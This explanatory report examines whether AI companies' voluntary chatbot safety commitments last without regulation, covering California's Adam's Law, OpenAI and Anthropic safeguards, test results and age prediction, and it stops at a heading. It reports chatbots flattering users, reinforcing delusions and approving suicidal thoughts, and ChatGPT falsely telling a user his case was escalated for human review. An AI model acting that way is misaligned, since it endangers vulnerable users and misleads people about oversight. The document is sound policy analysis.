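# Self-imposed safety commitments by AI companies, and whether they last without regulation

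## What a self-imposed commitment is and how it differs from compliance

Companies that sell AI chatbots make promises about how their products will treat users, and many of these promises go beyond what the law requires. For instance, a company may promise to keep sexual role-play away from minors or to direct users in crisis to a helpline. Because no authority ordered these measures, the company can in principle withdraw them at any time.

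One of the four commitments in OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) is to put the safety of teenagers first "even when it may conflict with other goals". OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and its other goals include winning users and earning money. The promise is easy to keep most of the time, but it starts to matter when a safeguard makes teenagers use the product less, or when they begin leaving for a rival without that safeguard. People who argue about whether OpenAI would keep its word then tend to give one of four answers. Customers may reward companies that protect them, which would make keeping the promise profitable. Competition may gradually weaken the promise. Companies may keep it only as long as they fear new laws and lawsuits. Or a company may bind itself in advance, so that breaking its word would harm it.

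These promises respond to fairly specific harms. Users can become dependent on a chatbot for company or comfort, and an analysis by the California Senate's judiciary committee notes that many studies and reports point to the products' addictive nature. Chatbots can also reinforce delusions, because models tend towards sycophancy, meaning that they flatter users or agree with them when they should not. Some users have died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. In a California Senate press release, legislators said that ChatGPT presented itself to Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, as the only one who could understand his pain, and that it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did. Adults are at risk too. The Decoder reported that Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan, died by suicide in July 2025 after ChatGPT had allegedly responded with approval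 to his suicidal thoughts for several hours, showing a crisis number only once. Sexual content also reaches minors, partly through companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or role-play. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants a federal law on the subject, says that chatbots that will play romantic or sexual roles are popular among teenagers.

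### Promise, policy and safeguard

A self-imposed commitment is a company's stated promise to act, or not to act, in a way that no law in force requires. A safeguard is a working measure in the product that carries out the promise, such as a filter, an alert to a parent or an age limit. Between the two there is usually an internal policy, which is the company's instructions to staff on what to build and how to train the model. A company can have any of the three without the others.

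OpenAI's measures for teenagers show that a promise, a policy and a product can arrive at different times. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it would rank safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenage users. This depended on knowing which users were teenagers, and OpenAI was still building the system that would estimate a person's age from how they used ChatGPT. The policy was a set of under-18 principles in the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. O’Leary (2026), a vice president at the company, explains in *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety* that under these principles ChatGPT may not engage romantically with teenagers, foster their emotional dependence on it or pass itself off as a person or a sentient being. The product came in August 2026, with OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Anyone whom the system estimates to be under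 18, or who gives an age between 13 and 17, is now automatically placed in a version with break reminders, tighter rules on self-harm and sexual content, and safety alerts for parents who have linked their accounts.

A safeguard may not work even after a company launches it. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens that autumn and found failures in five key areas. OpenAI's four commitments include encouraging real-world support in times of need, but according to the test results that Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes, ChatGPT "failed to reliably recommend" a hotline or a professional to teenagers in crisis, in conversations about suicide, disordered eating and impaired reality.

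Internal policies are the hardest of the three to see from outside. The same advocacy group cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training its chatbots to message users first, which parents could not have learned from any public promise. The stated aim was to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

Three more terms describe what happens to a commitment over time. Durability is whether the commitment stays in force, and whether the company still carries it out, after keeping it becomes burdensome. A promise that has never been burdensome to keep has not yet shown durability, however old it is. Erosion is the weakening of a commitment by repeal, rewording, exceptions, or a lack of staff or enforcement. A company can therefore erode a promise without changing its text, for example by moving the engineers who maintain its age prediction to other work. Decoupling is a lasting gap between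 a company's policy and its practice. It can exist without any decline, since the company may never have followed the policy. The Common Sense Media results would count as decoupling if the gap persisted, but one round of tests two months after a launch cannot establish that it did.

### Voluntary and compliance programmes, point by point

A compliance programme is the staff, rules and records a company uses to meet duties that an outside authority can enforce. California's legislature has regulated much of what OpenAI had already promised, which allows a close comparison between self-imposed commitments and compliance. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which governs companion chatbots that children use. The law defines these chatbots by what they can do, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well, as Eichen and Leong (2026)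 point out in *Adam's Law*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its duties begin that July.

A self-imposed commitment differs from compliance first in who sets the standard. OpenAI itself chose to remind teenagers more often to take a break when they spend a long time in ChatGPT. The legislature chose to set limits. Under the text of the law published by CalMatters (2026), the default settings cap a child's use at one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change them. Companies also help to write the rules that bind them, which blurs the distinction. OpenAI backed SB 1119 before Newsom signed it, and O'Leary welcomed the drafters' efforts to preserve responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) found that technology companies were working on the wording of state bills and seeking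 exemptions for some of their main products.

A company can change its own promise at any time by editing a web page, whereas changing a statute takes a public vote, so a law is harder to weaken once it exists. However, much of the weakening can happen before a law passes. Drafts of SB 1119 included a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and they mentioned punitive damages, but the final text contains neither. The version that the California Senate committee analysed required audits every year, and the final text requires them every two years.

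The two programmes also differ in the records they produce. A company that makes a voluntary promise chooses which records to keep and which to publish. OpenAI has begun to publish test results for under-18 users in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The law does not currently require this, so OpenAI could stop with the next model. Under Adam's Law, an operator must assess the risks to children in writing before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and must document what it did to reduce them. It must keep the documents an auditor needs while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterwards. When a conversation shows serious self-harm or a risk of it, the operator must keep the record for at least three years if it has had to alert a parent or learns that the child came to serious harm.

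Voluntary promises are checked only by those who choose to check them. The nonprofit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, and OpenAI lists it among the organisations with which it shares lessons and best practices. Such testers see only what a user sees. They have no right to see internal documents, and nobody has to answer their questions. The law gives an independent auditor the right to see those documents, and the auditor's first report is due by 2029. The operator must then send a summary to California's Attorney General, who can obtain the full report for cause, and post a shorter summary online. The full report stays confidential, so parents will learn less from it than the state does.

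A company that breaks its own promise risks bad press, lost customers and perhaps a claim that the promise deceived consumers. Under Adam's Law, a company faces civil penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also sue for breaches of the main safety requirements, but emotional harm qualifies only if the distress is serious.

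The difference may be clearest when budgets are cut. If a company halves the team behind a voluntary safeguard, no outsider has standing to object, and probably no outsider will know. Compliance staff have some protection. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2010), in its guidelines for organisations convicted of federal crimes, expects a company to give the people who run its compliance programme "adequate resources, appropriate authority, and direct access" to the board or a part of it. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors ask whether a programme has the resources and power to function. Neither document forbids a cut, but both make one risky, because a company that has severely underfunded its programme will struggle to defend that decision when it gets into trouble. Both concern criminal cases, and the penalties in Adam's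 Law are civil, so they apply to chatbots only by analogy. But the auditors under Adam's Law must also assess whether the operator has put senior people in charge of its controls and given them real power, and that assessment ought to reveal a badly depleted team.

### What each kind of programme does better

Voluntary programmes are faster than legislation. OpenAI went from a promise in 2025 to a separate product for teenagers in August 2026. Most duties under Adam's Law will not take effect until almost a year after that launch, and operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit before 2032. A company can also act on a harm that legislators did not think of or could not agree on. Adam's Law provides for a notice to parents when a child seems about to attempt suicide or self-harm. OpenAI is adding alerts related to eating disorders, and it now also notifies parents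 whose child loses an account over violent threats. A law about children does not protect adult users from dependence or delusions, and any protection the product gives them is there mostly because the company chose to build it.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, also wants to preserve speed and breadth. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose favours industry standards, parental controls and narrow rules aimed at documented harms. State legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, and Ambrose fears a patchwork of laws that would burden companies without doing much for children. Trade associations made a similar complaint about SB 1119. According to a California Assembly analysis, a coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce called the bill's duties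 overly prescriptive and burdensome, and another group argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups.

These groups have an interest in lighter rules, but the worry has some basis, because compliance can shrink to paperwork. The U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors to ask whether a compliance programme works in practice, which would hardly be necessary if good design and a decent budget guaranteed results. Adam's Law has the same weakness. Its audits examine an operator's internal controls, processes and systems, including the operator's tests of its own measures. An operator could have all of these in order and still sell a chatbot that handles a crisis badly forty messages into a conversation. An easier way to avoid nearly all of the new duties is to identify minors and shut them out, as Eichen and Leong explain, and some of those teenagers will presumably go elsewhere.

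Companies must comply with a law whether or not they agree to it, while a self-imposed commitment binds at most the company that made it. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards even if the large companies keep every promise. A state statute also covers those chatbots within the state, at least on paper.

### Degrees of "without regulation"

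Whether a promise is voluntary depends on how far the law already covers the conduct. At the lowest level no law applies at all, but few promises about chatbots are in that position. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them. General law still applies to these companies, as it does to any other. Zane Shamblin's parents are suing OpenAI on the ground that it made its model seem human without adequate safeguards, a claim that doesn't require a chatbot statute. But general law lacks detail, so a company learns what reasonable care meant only after someone has been harmed and a court has ruled.

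Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion bot laws by September 2026. Only those of New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a protocol that detects suicidal thoughts and refers users to help. Ten also add protections for minors. New York was one of the two exceptions until October, when its governor signed a law that bars twelve categories of unsafe features for children from January 2027, as LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

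Tobey and colleagues found that in most of the twelve states, a provider owes minors special protection only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor, so a provider that avoids finding out may owe them less. Colorado requires reasonable efforts to estimate age. Adam's Law makes operators choose between determining every user's age and giving everyone the protections meant for children. Connecticut forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

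The same safeguard can be voluntary and compulsory at once. OpenAI's break reminders for teenagers are an example. Since January 2026, California's earlier chatbot law, SB 243, has required a reminder every three hours for users whom the operator knows to be minors. If ChatGPT falls under that law, a reminder every three hours is compliance in California, and any reminder beyond that is a self-imposed commitment. In a state without such a rule, the whole feature is voluntary. When the hard time limits of Adam's Law take effect in July 2027, much of what OpenAI now does by choice for Californian teenagers will become mandatory. Testing whether the company keeps its promises without regulation therefore means looking at what these laws don't cover, or at the years before them. Even then, the prospect of a law may have influenced what the company did.

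### A promise written as a stopgap

Some voluntary commitments are meant to last only until regulation replaces them. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight pledges that the Biden administration had negotiated. They pledged, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of weaknesses before release, to protect unreleased models from theft, to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. According to the preamble of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies intend the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

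The clause states an intention but sets no date or penalty. It doesn't say who decides when a regulation covers substantially the same issues, or whether a state law would be enough. If no regulation ever came, the pledges would in theory run forever, with no more force than they had at the start. The companies that made them could also influence whether regulation came. Morrison Foerster's law firm note *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* said at the time that the pledges might guide later regulation or might forestall it, because Congress would feel less urgency if companies were following guidelines voluntarily.

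The pledges also offered little to users of companion chatbots. Pledges about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the company's most advanced model at the time, so they did not cover a chatbot that ran on an older or smaller model. The words "protecting children" appear once, in a list of general aims attached to a pledge about research, and emotional dependence and self-harm do not appear. By one count that Americans for Responsible Innovation cites, the companies kept about half of these pledges, but keeping all of them would have done little for a teenager in a suicidal crisis.

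Federal regulation did not replace the pledges. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that President Trump published a new set of voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection had signed in 2023 but did not sign the new commitments. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) described a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls, and concluded that the United States would stay with self-regulation for the major developers.

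## How companies build safeguards for users' wellbeing

As long as the United States relies on self-regulation at the federal level, much of a chatbot user's protection depends on decisions by the company's staff. OpenAI's October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, which was meant to improve how it responds to people in distress, is a good example because the company published more about it than usual. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes five steps: define the problem, begin to measure it, check the definitions with outside experts, reduce the risk by retraining the model and changing the product, and keep measuring. Someone also has to decide whether a new model is good enough to launch, and what happens after the product recognises a user in trouble.

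### Naming and measuring the harm

OpenAI focused on three harms in the October update: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Its staff write detailed guides, which they call taxonomies, describing what conversations involving such harms look like and how the model should and should not respond. The guide on emotional reliance separates "healthy engagement" from worrying use, such as when someone seems exclusively attached to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or their own wellbeing.

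The wording of that definition matters because staff will measure and train against it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They describe a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT the most. This is a correlation, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Still, a definition based on signs of attachment could miss someone who spends six hours a day with ChatGPT and never mentions it. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to prefer a definition that excludes heavy use. The clinicians it consulted agreed with its areas of focus, but they reviewed those areas after the company had chosen them.

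Outsiders cannot see that a company's safeguards omit a harm if nobody has named it. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told a newspaper that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI did not study its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until 2024.

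In its October update, the company gave its first public estimates of how common these harms are. The last column below applies those estimates to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at about that time.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
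| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. But that figure measures vulnerability, and most vulnerable people will not have a crisis in any given week.

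OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as it refines its definitions, and that later measurements may not be comparable with the current ones. This warning is reasonable for a new kind of measurement, but a narrower definition could lower the reported rate without making any user better off, and an outsider would struggle to tell this from a real improvement.

### What the clinicians do

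OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who between them have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with the October update. They wrote ideal responses to difficult prompts, analysed what the models had written, rated the safety of different models' responses and gave general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed more than 1,800 responses.

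Clinicians who judged whether responses from OpenAI's model were desirable or undesirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, where random choices would have produced 50% agreement. In roughly a quarter of the judgements, then, clinical opinion did not settle what the model should do, and OpenAI presumably made the decision itself.

A separate group, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, advises OpenAI on broader questions. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says that individual members helped the company decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. OpenAI keeps the final say, writing, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the council unanimously opposed a planned erotic mode in January 2026, after OpenAI had already told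 it that the plan would go ahead.

OpenAI also chooses the members. The council initially had no suicide prevention expert, according to the headline of one news article, *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* named eight members at the launch. By June 2026 OpenAI's own page listed six, leaving out Andrew Przybylski of Oxford and Sara Johansen of Stanford without noting the change. Johansen had joined the company by August, when OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) quoted her as its head of mental health and well-being product policy. She probably has more influence in that job than she had on the council, but her move left the council with one fewer outsider.

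Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also combines its own specialists with outside advice. The ASU+GSV Summit speaker profile *Ryn Linthicum* describes Linthicum as Anthropic's head of user well-being policy, with a team that covers mental health, child safety, human trafficking and adult content. In December 2025 Anthropic said it had begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is gathering guidance from clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts. Neither company says any outside adviser has a veto.

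Companies can easily neglect advice because they don't have to announce that they have set it aside. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that researchers proposed having ChatGPT remind people to take breaks, but the idea was set aside for months. OpenAI eventually added the reminders. If it hadn't, the public would probably not have known about the proposal.

### From a written rule to a trained model

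With the October update, OpenAI made several existing goals in its Model Spec more explicit: the model should respect users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, respond safely to signs of delusion or mania, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk.

A written rule takes effect only when a company trains its model to follow it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Staff first train the model on ideal responses written by people or by other models. The model then answers many prompts, and staff score each answer with several reward signals and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. How staff weight these signals shapes the model's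 behaviour.

A safeguard can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, although the company's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Staff had added a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and users tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked good by itself, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

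Anthropic shapes Claude by training it with rewards, drawing on people's preferences and on data that reflects the company's own idea of Claude's character. It also writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that Claude receives before every conversation on Claude.ai, which includes guidance on sensitive subjects. Companies can change a system prompt quickly. OpenAI changed its own late on a Sunday night to make GPT-4o flatter users less, before it withdrew the model. Because Anthropic publishes its system prompts, outsiders can notice when a line about vulnerable users disappears, but they cannot see the reward signals used in training.

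Even the examples a company selects can show how hard the rule is to apply. OpenAI published a model answer to a user who says they prefer talking to AI over talking to people. In it, ChatGPT praises human company, then prolongs the conversation by asking what makes talking with ChatGPT feel easier or better. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that this invites a dependent user to keep chatting and to compliment the chatbot. A clinician might defend the question as a way to learn what the person is missing.

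### What the test scores measure

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it on conversations that its staff chose because models tend to fail on them. On more than 1,000 conversations about emotional reliance, an automated grader judged that the updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines 97% of the time, up from 50% for the version released in August. The score for psychosis, mania and similar conditions rose from 27% to 92%, and the score for suicide and self-harm rose from 77% to 91%.

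The size of the improvement depends on who measured it and against what. For emotional reliance, failures fell by more than 90% on the automated test and, by OpenAI's estimate, by about 80% in real use. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The different baselines explain some of the gap. But the automated grader measures agreement with OpenAI's own guidelines, and clinicians agree with one another only about three quarters of the time, so a 97% score can't mean that they would approve of 97% of the answers. eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025) reports a less favorable outside test, in which British psychologists found that the free version still gave troubling advice.

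Training a model to improve in one area can also make it worse in another. On OpenAI's wider set of tests, most scores rose between August and October, but the score for extremist content fell from 0.933 to 0.925. The drop is small, and staff would miss a change like this if they tested only what they had set out to improve.

The test results Anthropic published in December 2025 include some poor ones. On single messages that clearly involved a risk of suicide or self-harm, its latest models at the time responded appropriately at least 98.6% of the time. In longer conversations, the figure was 86% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 78% for Sonnet 4.5, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic ran these tests without the system prompt to see how the models behave without it.

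A harder test used real conversations, often with an older Claude model, that had already become worrying. The new model had to continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. This makes changing course difficult because models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said. Opus 4.5 recovered 91% of the time in the suicide and self-harm tests, but only 10% of the time in the sycophancy tests, where Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, recovered 37% of the time.

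Anthropic attributes the gap to a trade-off between warmth and candour. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which some users could find excessive, and it reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5. On a different test, in which one Claude model plays a user over dozens of exchanges and another grades the result, Opus 4.5 did much better than Opus 4.1. Still, Anthropic itself decided how much disagreement users should face, and it evidently did not consider a score of 10% on the harder test a reason to withhold the model.

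### Detecting a crisis and bringing in other people

Besides training the model, companies can use separate systems to detect users who may need help from a person. On Claude.ai, a small AI model called a classifier scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide or self-harm. If it finds either, a banner offers the user a helpline or a chat with a trained person. ThroughLine, which maintains a verified network of crisis services in more than 170 countries, supplies the contacts. Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm describes this detection only for its own consumer product, so a companion app that another firm builds on Claude would presumably need its own detection system.

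Rare events are hard to detect accurately. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 100 in every million. In a million messages, a classifier that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would find 90 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so eleven out of twelve flags would be wrong. A stricter classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people. A false alarm does little damage if it only produces a banner with a phone number, but it is much more serious if it leads the company to contact a relative.

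OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an alert for adult users that began to roll out in May 2026. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to approach the contact themselves. A small team of trained reviewers then checks the case. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in.

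OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature protects only people who set it up beforehand, and they can remove the contact at any time, even during a crisis. OpenAI had good reason to make it voluntary, since many adults would stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them to their family. The company says it tries to review each case in under an hour, but it does not commit to employing a set number of reviewers.

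Danger can also build up over a long conversation or across several. After Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one remedy, safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations if a serious concern arises. Clinicians advised on when to create a note, how much of the past to include and how long it should be treated as relevant.

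In OpenAI's internal tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The company did not give the starting rates with these gains, so readers can't tell from them how often the model still responded unsafely. If the 39% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 30% to about 42%, or from 70% to about 97%.

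### Deciding whether to launch

The best-documented launch decision is OpenAI's release of a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and safety, had experienced staff talk to the model, and gave it to a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy, which Anthropic had been testing for since 2022.

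Users in the A/B test liked the new version, known internally as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that those users were also more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. OpenAI launched it anyway on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. On the company's account, the main failure was a missing test, which it could fix by writing one. A new test would help less if, as the employees describe, the people whose job was to notice the problem did notice it, and the company gave more weight to figures on what users liked. Somebody would still have to give the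 test results more weight than those figures.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. Neither announcement sets a minimum score that a model must reach before release. Outsiders also can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to block launches, because blocked launches and overridden warnings normally leave no public trace.

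The withdrawal was a compromise, because OpenAI went back to a version from March that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had also described as too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people kept using a model that the company knew was flawed, and some of the worst cases the newspaper found date from that spring and summer.

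### Watching what happens afterwards

Monitoring finds only what staff set it up to find. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. They did not yet search for self-harm or psychological distress.

For nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self proved he couldn't die. With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of transcripts. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

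So OpenAI had tools that could recognise the problem, but they may not have been running on Brooks's conversation at the time, and employees may not have seen any flags. Either the company had not connected the tools to the product, or it had and nobody acted on the flags. The result for Brooks was the same, and outsiders could not have seen either failure if he had not shared his transcripts.

Brooks also tried to alert OpenAI himself. When he told ChatGPT that the company needed to know, it claimed that it had escalated the conversation and that the case was "marked for human review". This was false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team about severe psychological harm. The first personal reply explained how to change the name that ChatGPT used for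 him. After he objected, he received a general message about the model's errors, and a third attempt was no more successful.

Adler sympathizes with OpenAI over the volume of messages it receives, and accepts that many support staff are not equipped to deal with people in crisis. But a support desk is part of the safeguard when automated protections fail, and companies can easily save money by underfunding it. Adler recommends that companies staff these teams properly and test whether their chatbots are honest about their abilities.

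OpenAI says it now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says its safeguards staff can work with the people who train the model to change the model's reward signals or system prompt when monitoring turns up harmful answers. That feedback depends on someone having time to read what the monitoring finds.

### A separate version for teenagers

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, combines many of these measures in one product. OpenAI had introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents who linked their account to their child's could set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and turn off voice mode, image generation and its memory of past conversations, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches parental controls for ChatGPT to protect teens*. They could also turn off the extra content protections.

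The teen version adds features for schoolwork and safety. Study Mode leads students through a problem with questions and hints. Teenagers who seem to be trying to finish an assignment without doing the work see a reminder about Study Mode, and families can set Study Hours during which it is on by default. Teenagers also see an introduction to the protections when they start and a warning before they share private or sensitive images. The ban on romantic role-play now covers all romantic language.

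Parents cannot read their child's ChatGPT conversations, so they depend on alerts. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that testers posing as teenagers talked about self-harm for an hour without triggering one. A teenager can also undo the link to a parent's account, but eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* notes that the parent gets a notice when this happens.

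In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, technology writer Elgan (2026) asks why adults don't get the same protections. Elgan argues that OpenAI has shown it knows which features foster attachment and can turn them off, but leaves them on for adults because attachment is profitable. This goes too far in one respect, because the October 2025 update, which included training against emotional reliance, went into the default model that adults use. Adults can also reasonably expect to decide for themselves what kind of conversation they want. But they would still have that choice if OpenAI made the stricter version the default and let them switch it off, which it has not done.

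### Age prediction, with numbers

A teenager who gives a false age gets these protections only if the system detects that the age is false. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals the system uses: how long the account has existed, what time of day the person is active, how their use changes over time, and their stated age. When the prediction is uncertain, the system applies the protections for minors. Adults wrongly treated as minors can remove the protections by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking service.

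In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, this was the rate "at times", and ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, also attributes the 12% figure to the Journal. OpenAI has not published its own error rate.

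The other side of the trade-off is the number of adults the system mistakes for minors, which depends on how many adults use it and the error rate for adults. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a figure of more than 900 million weekly users, which leaves roughly 800 million adults. The 5% error rate for adults used below is purely an assumption.

| Mistake | People in the group | Error rate | People affected each week |
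|---|---|---|---|
| Minor taken for an adult | 100 million (reported) | 12% (reported) | 12 million |
| Adult taken for a minor | 800 million (assumed) | 5% (assumed) | 40 million |

The 12 million may be too high, because the 100 million may include teenagers who give their real age and so get the protections without any age prediction.

In effect, the system estimates how likely it is that an account belongs to a minor, and somebody at OpenAI decides how high that estimate must be before the account is treated as a minor's. Suppose a stricter setting halved the share of minors the system misses to 6% but doubled the share of adults it mistakes for minors to 10%. Another 6 million minors would get the protections, but another 40 million adults would lose access to content they are entitled to see or would have to send in a selfie. Because ChatGPT has about eight adults for every minor, each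 percentage point of error affects eight times as many adults as minors.

Adults who are placed in the teen version complain, as they did when the system rolled out, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, but a 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult has no reason to tell anyone. OpenAI therefore hears far more about misclassified adults than misclassified teens, and the easiest way to reduce the complaints is to relax the setting. An expert quoted in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* pointed out that the company has not published how often the system errs in either direction. Without those figures, parents can't tell whether OpenAI relaxes the setting.

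## Two opposed views of whether the market rewards safeguards

OpenAI's decision about how strict to make its age prediction is partly commercial, because adults mistaken for minors may cancel their subscriptions. Where no law dictates the choice, customers, investors and staff can still push a company toward stricter or looser safeguards. Some people believe that protecting users is profitable, at least over several years. Others reply that chatbot companies earn money from engagement (how often, how long and how persistently people use a product), which safeguards tend to reduce.

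### The business case

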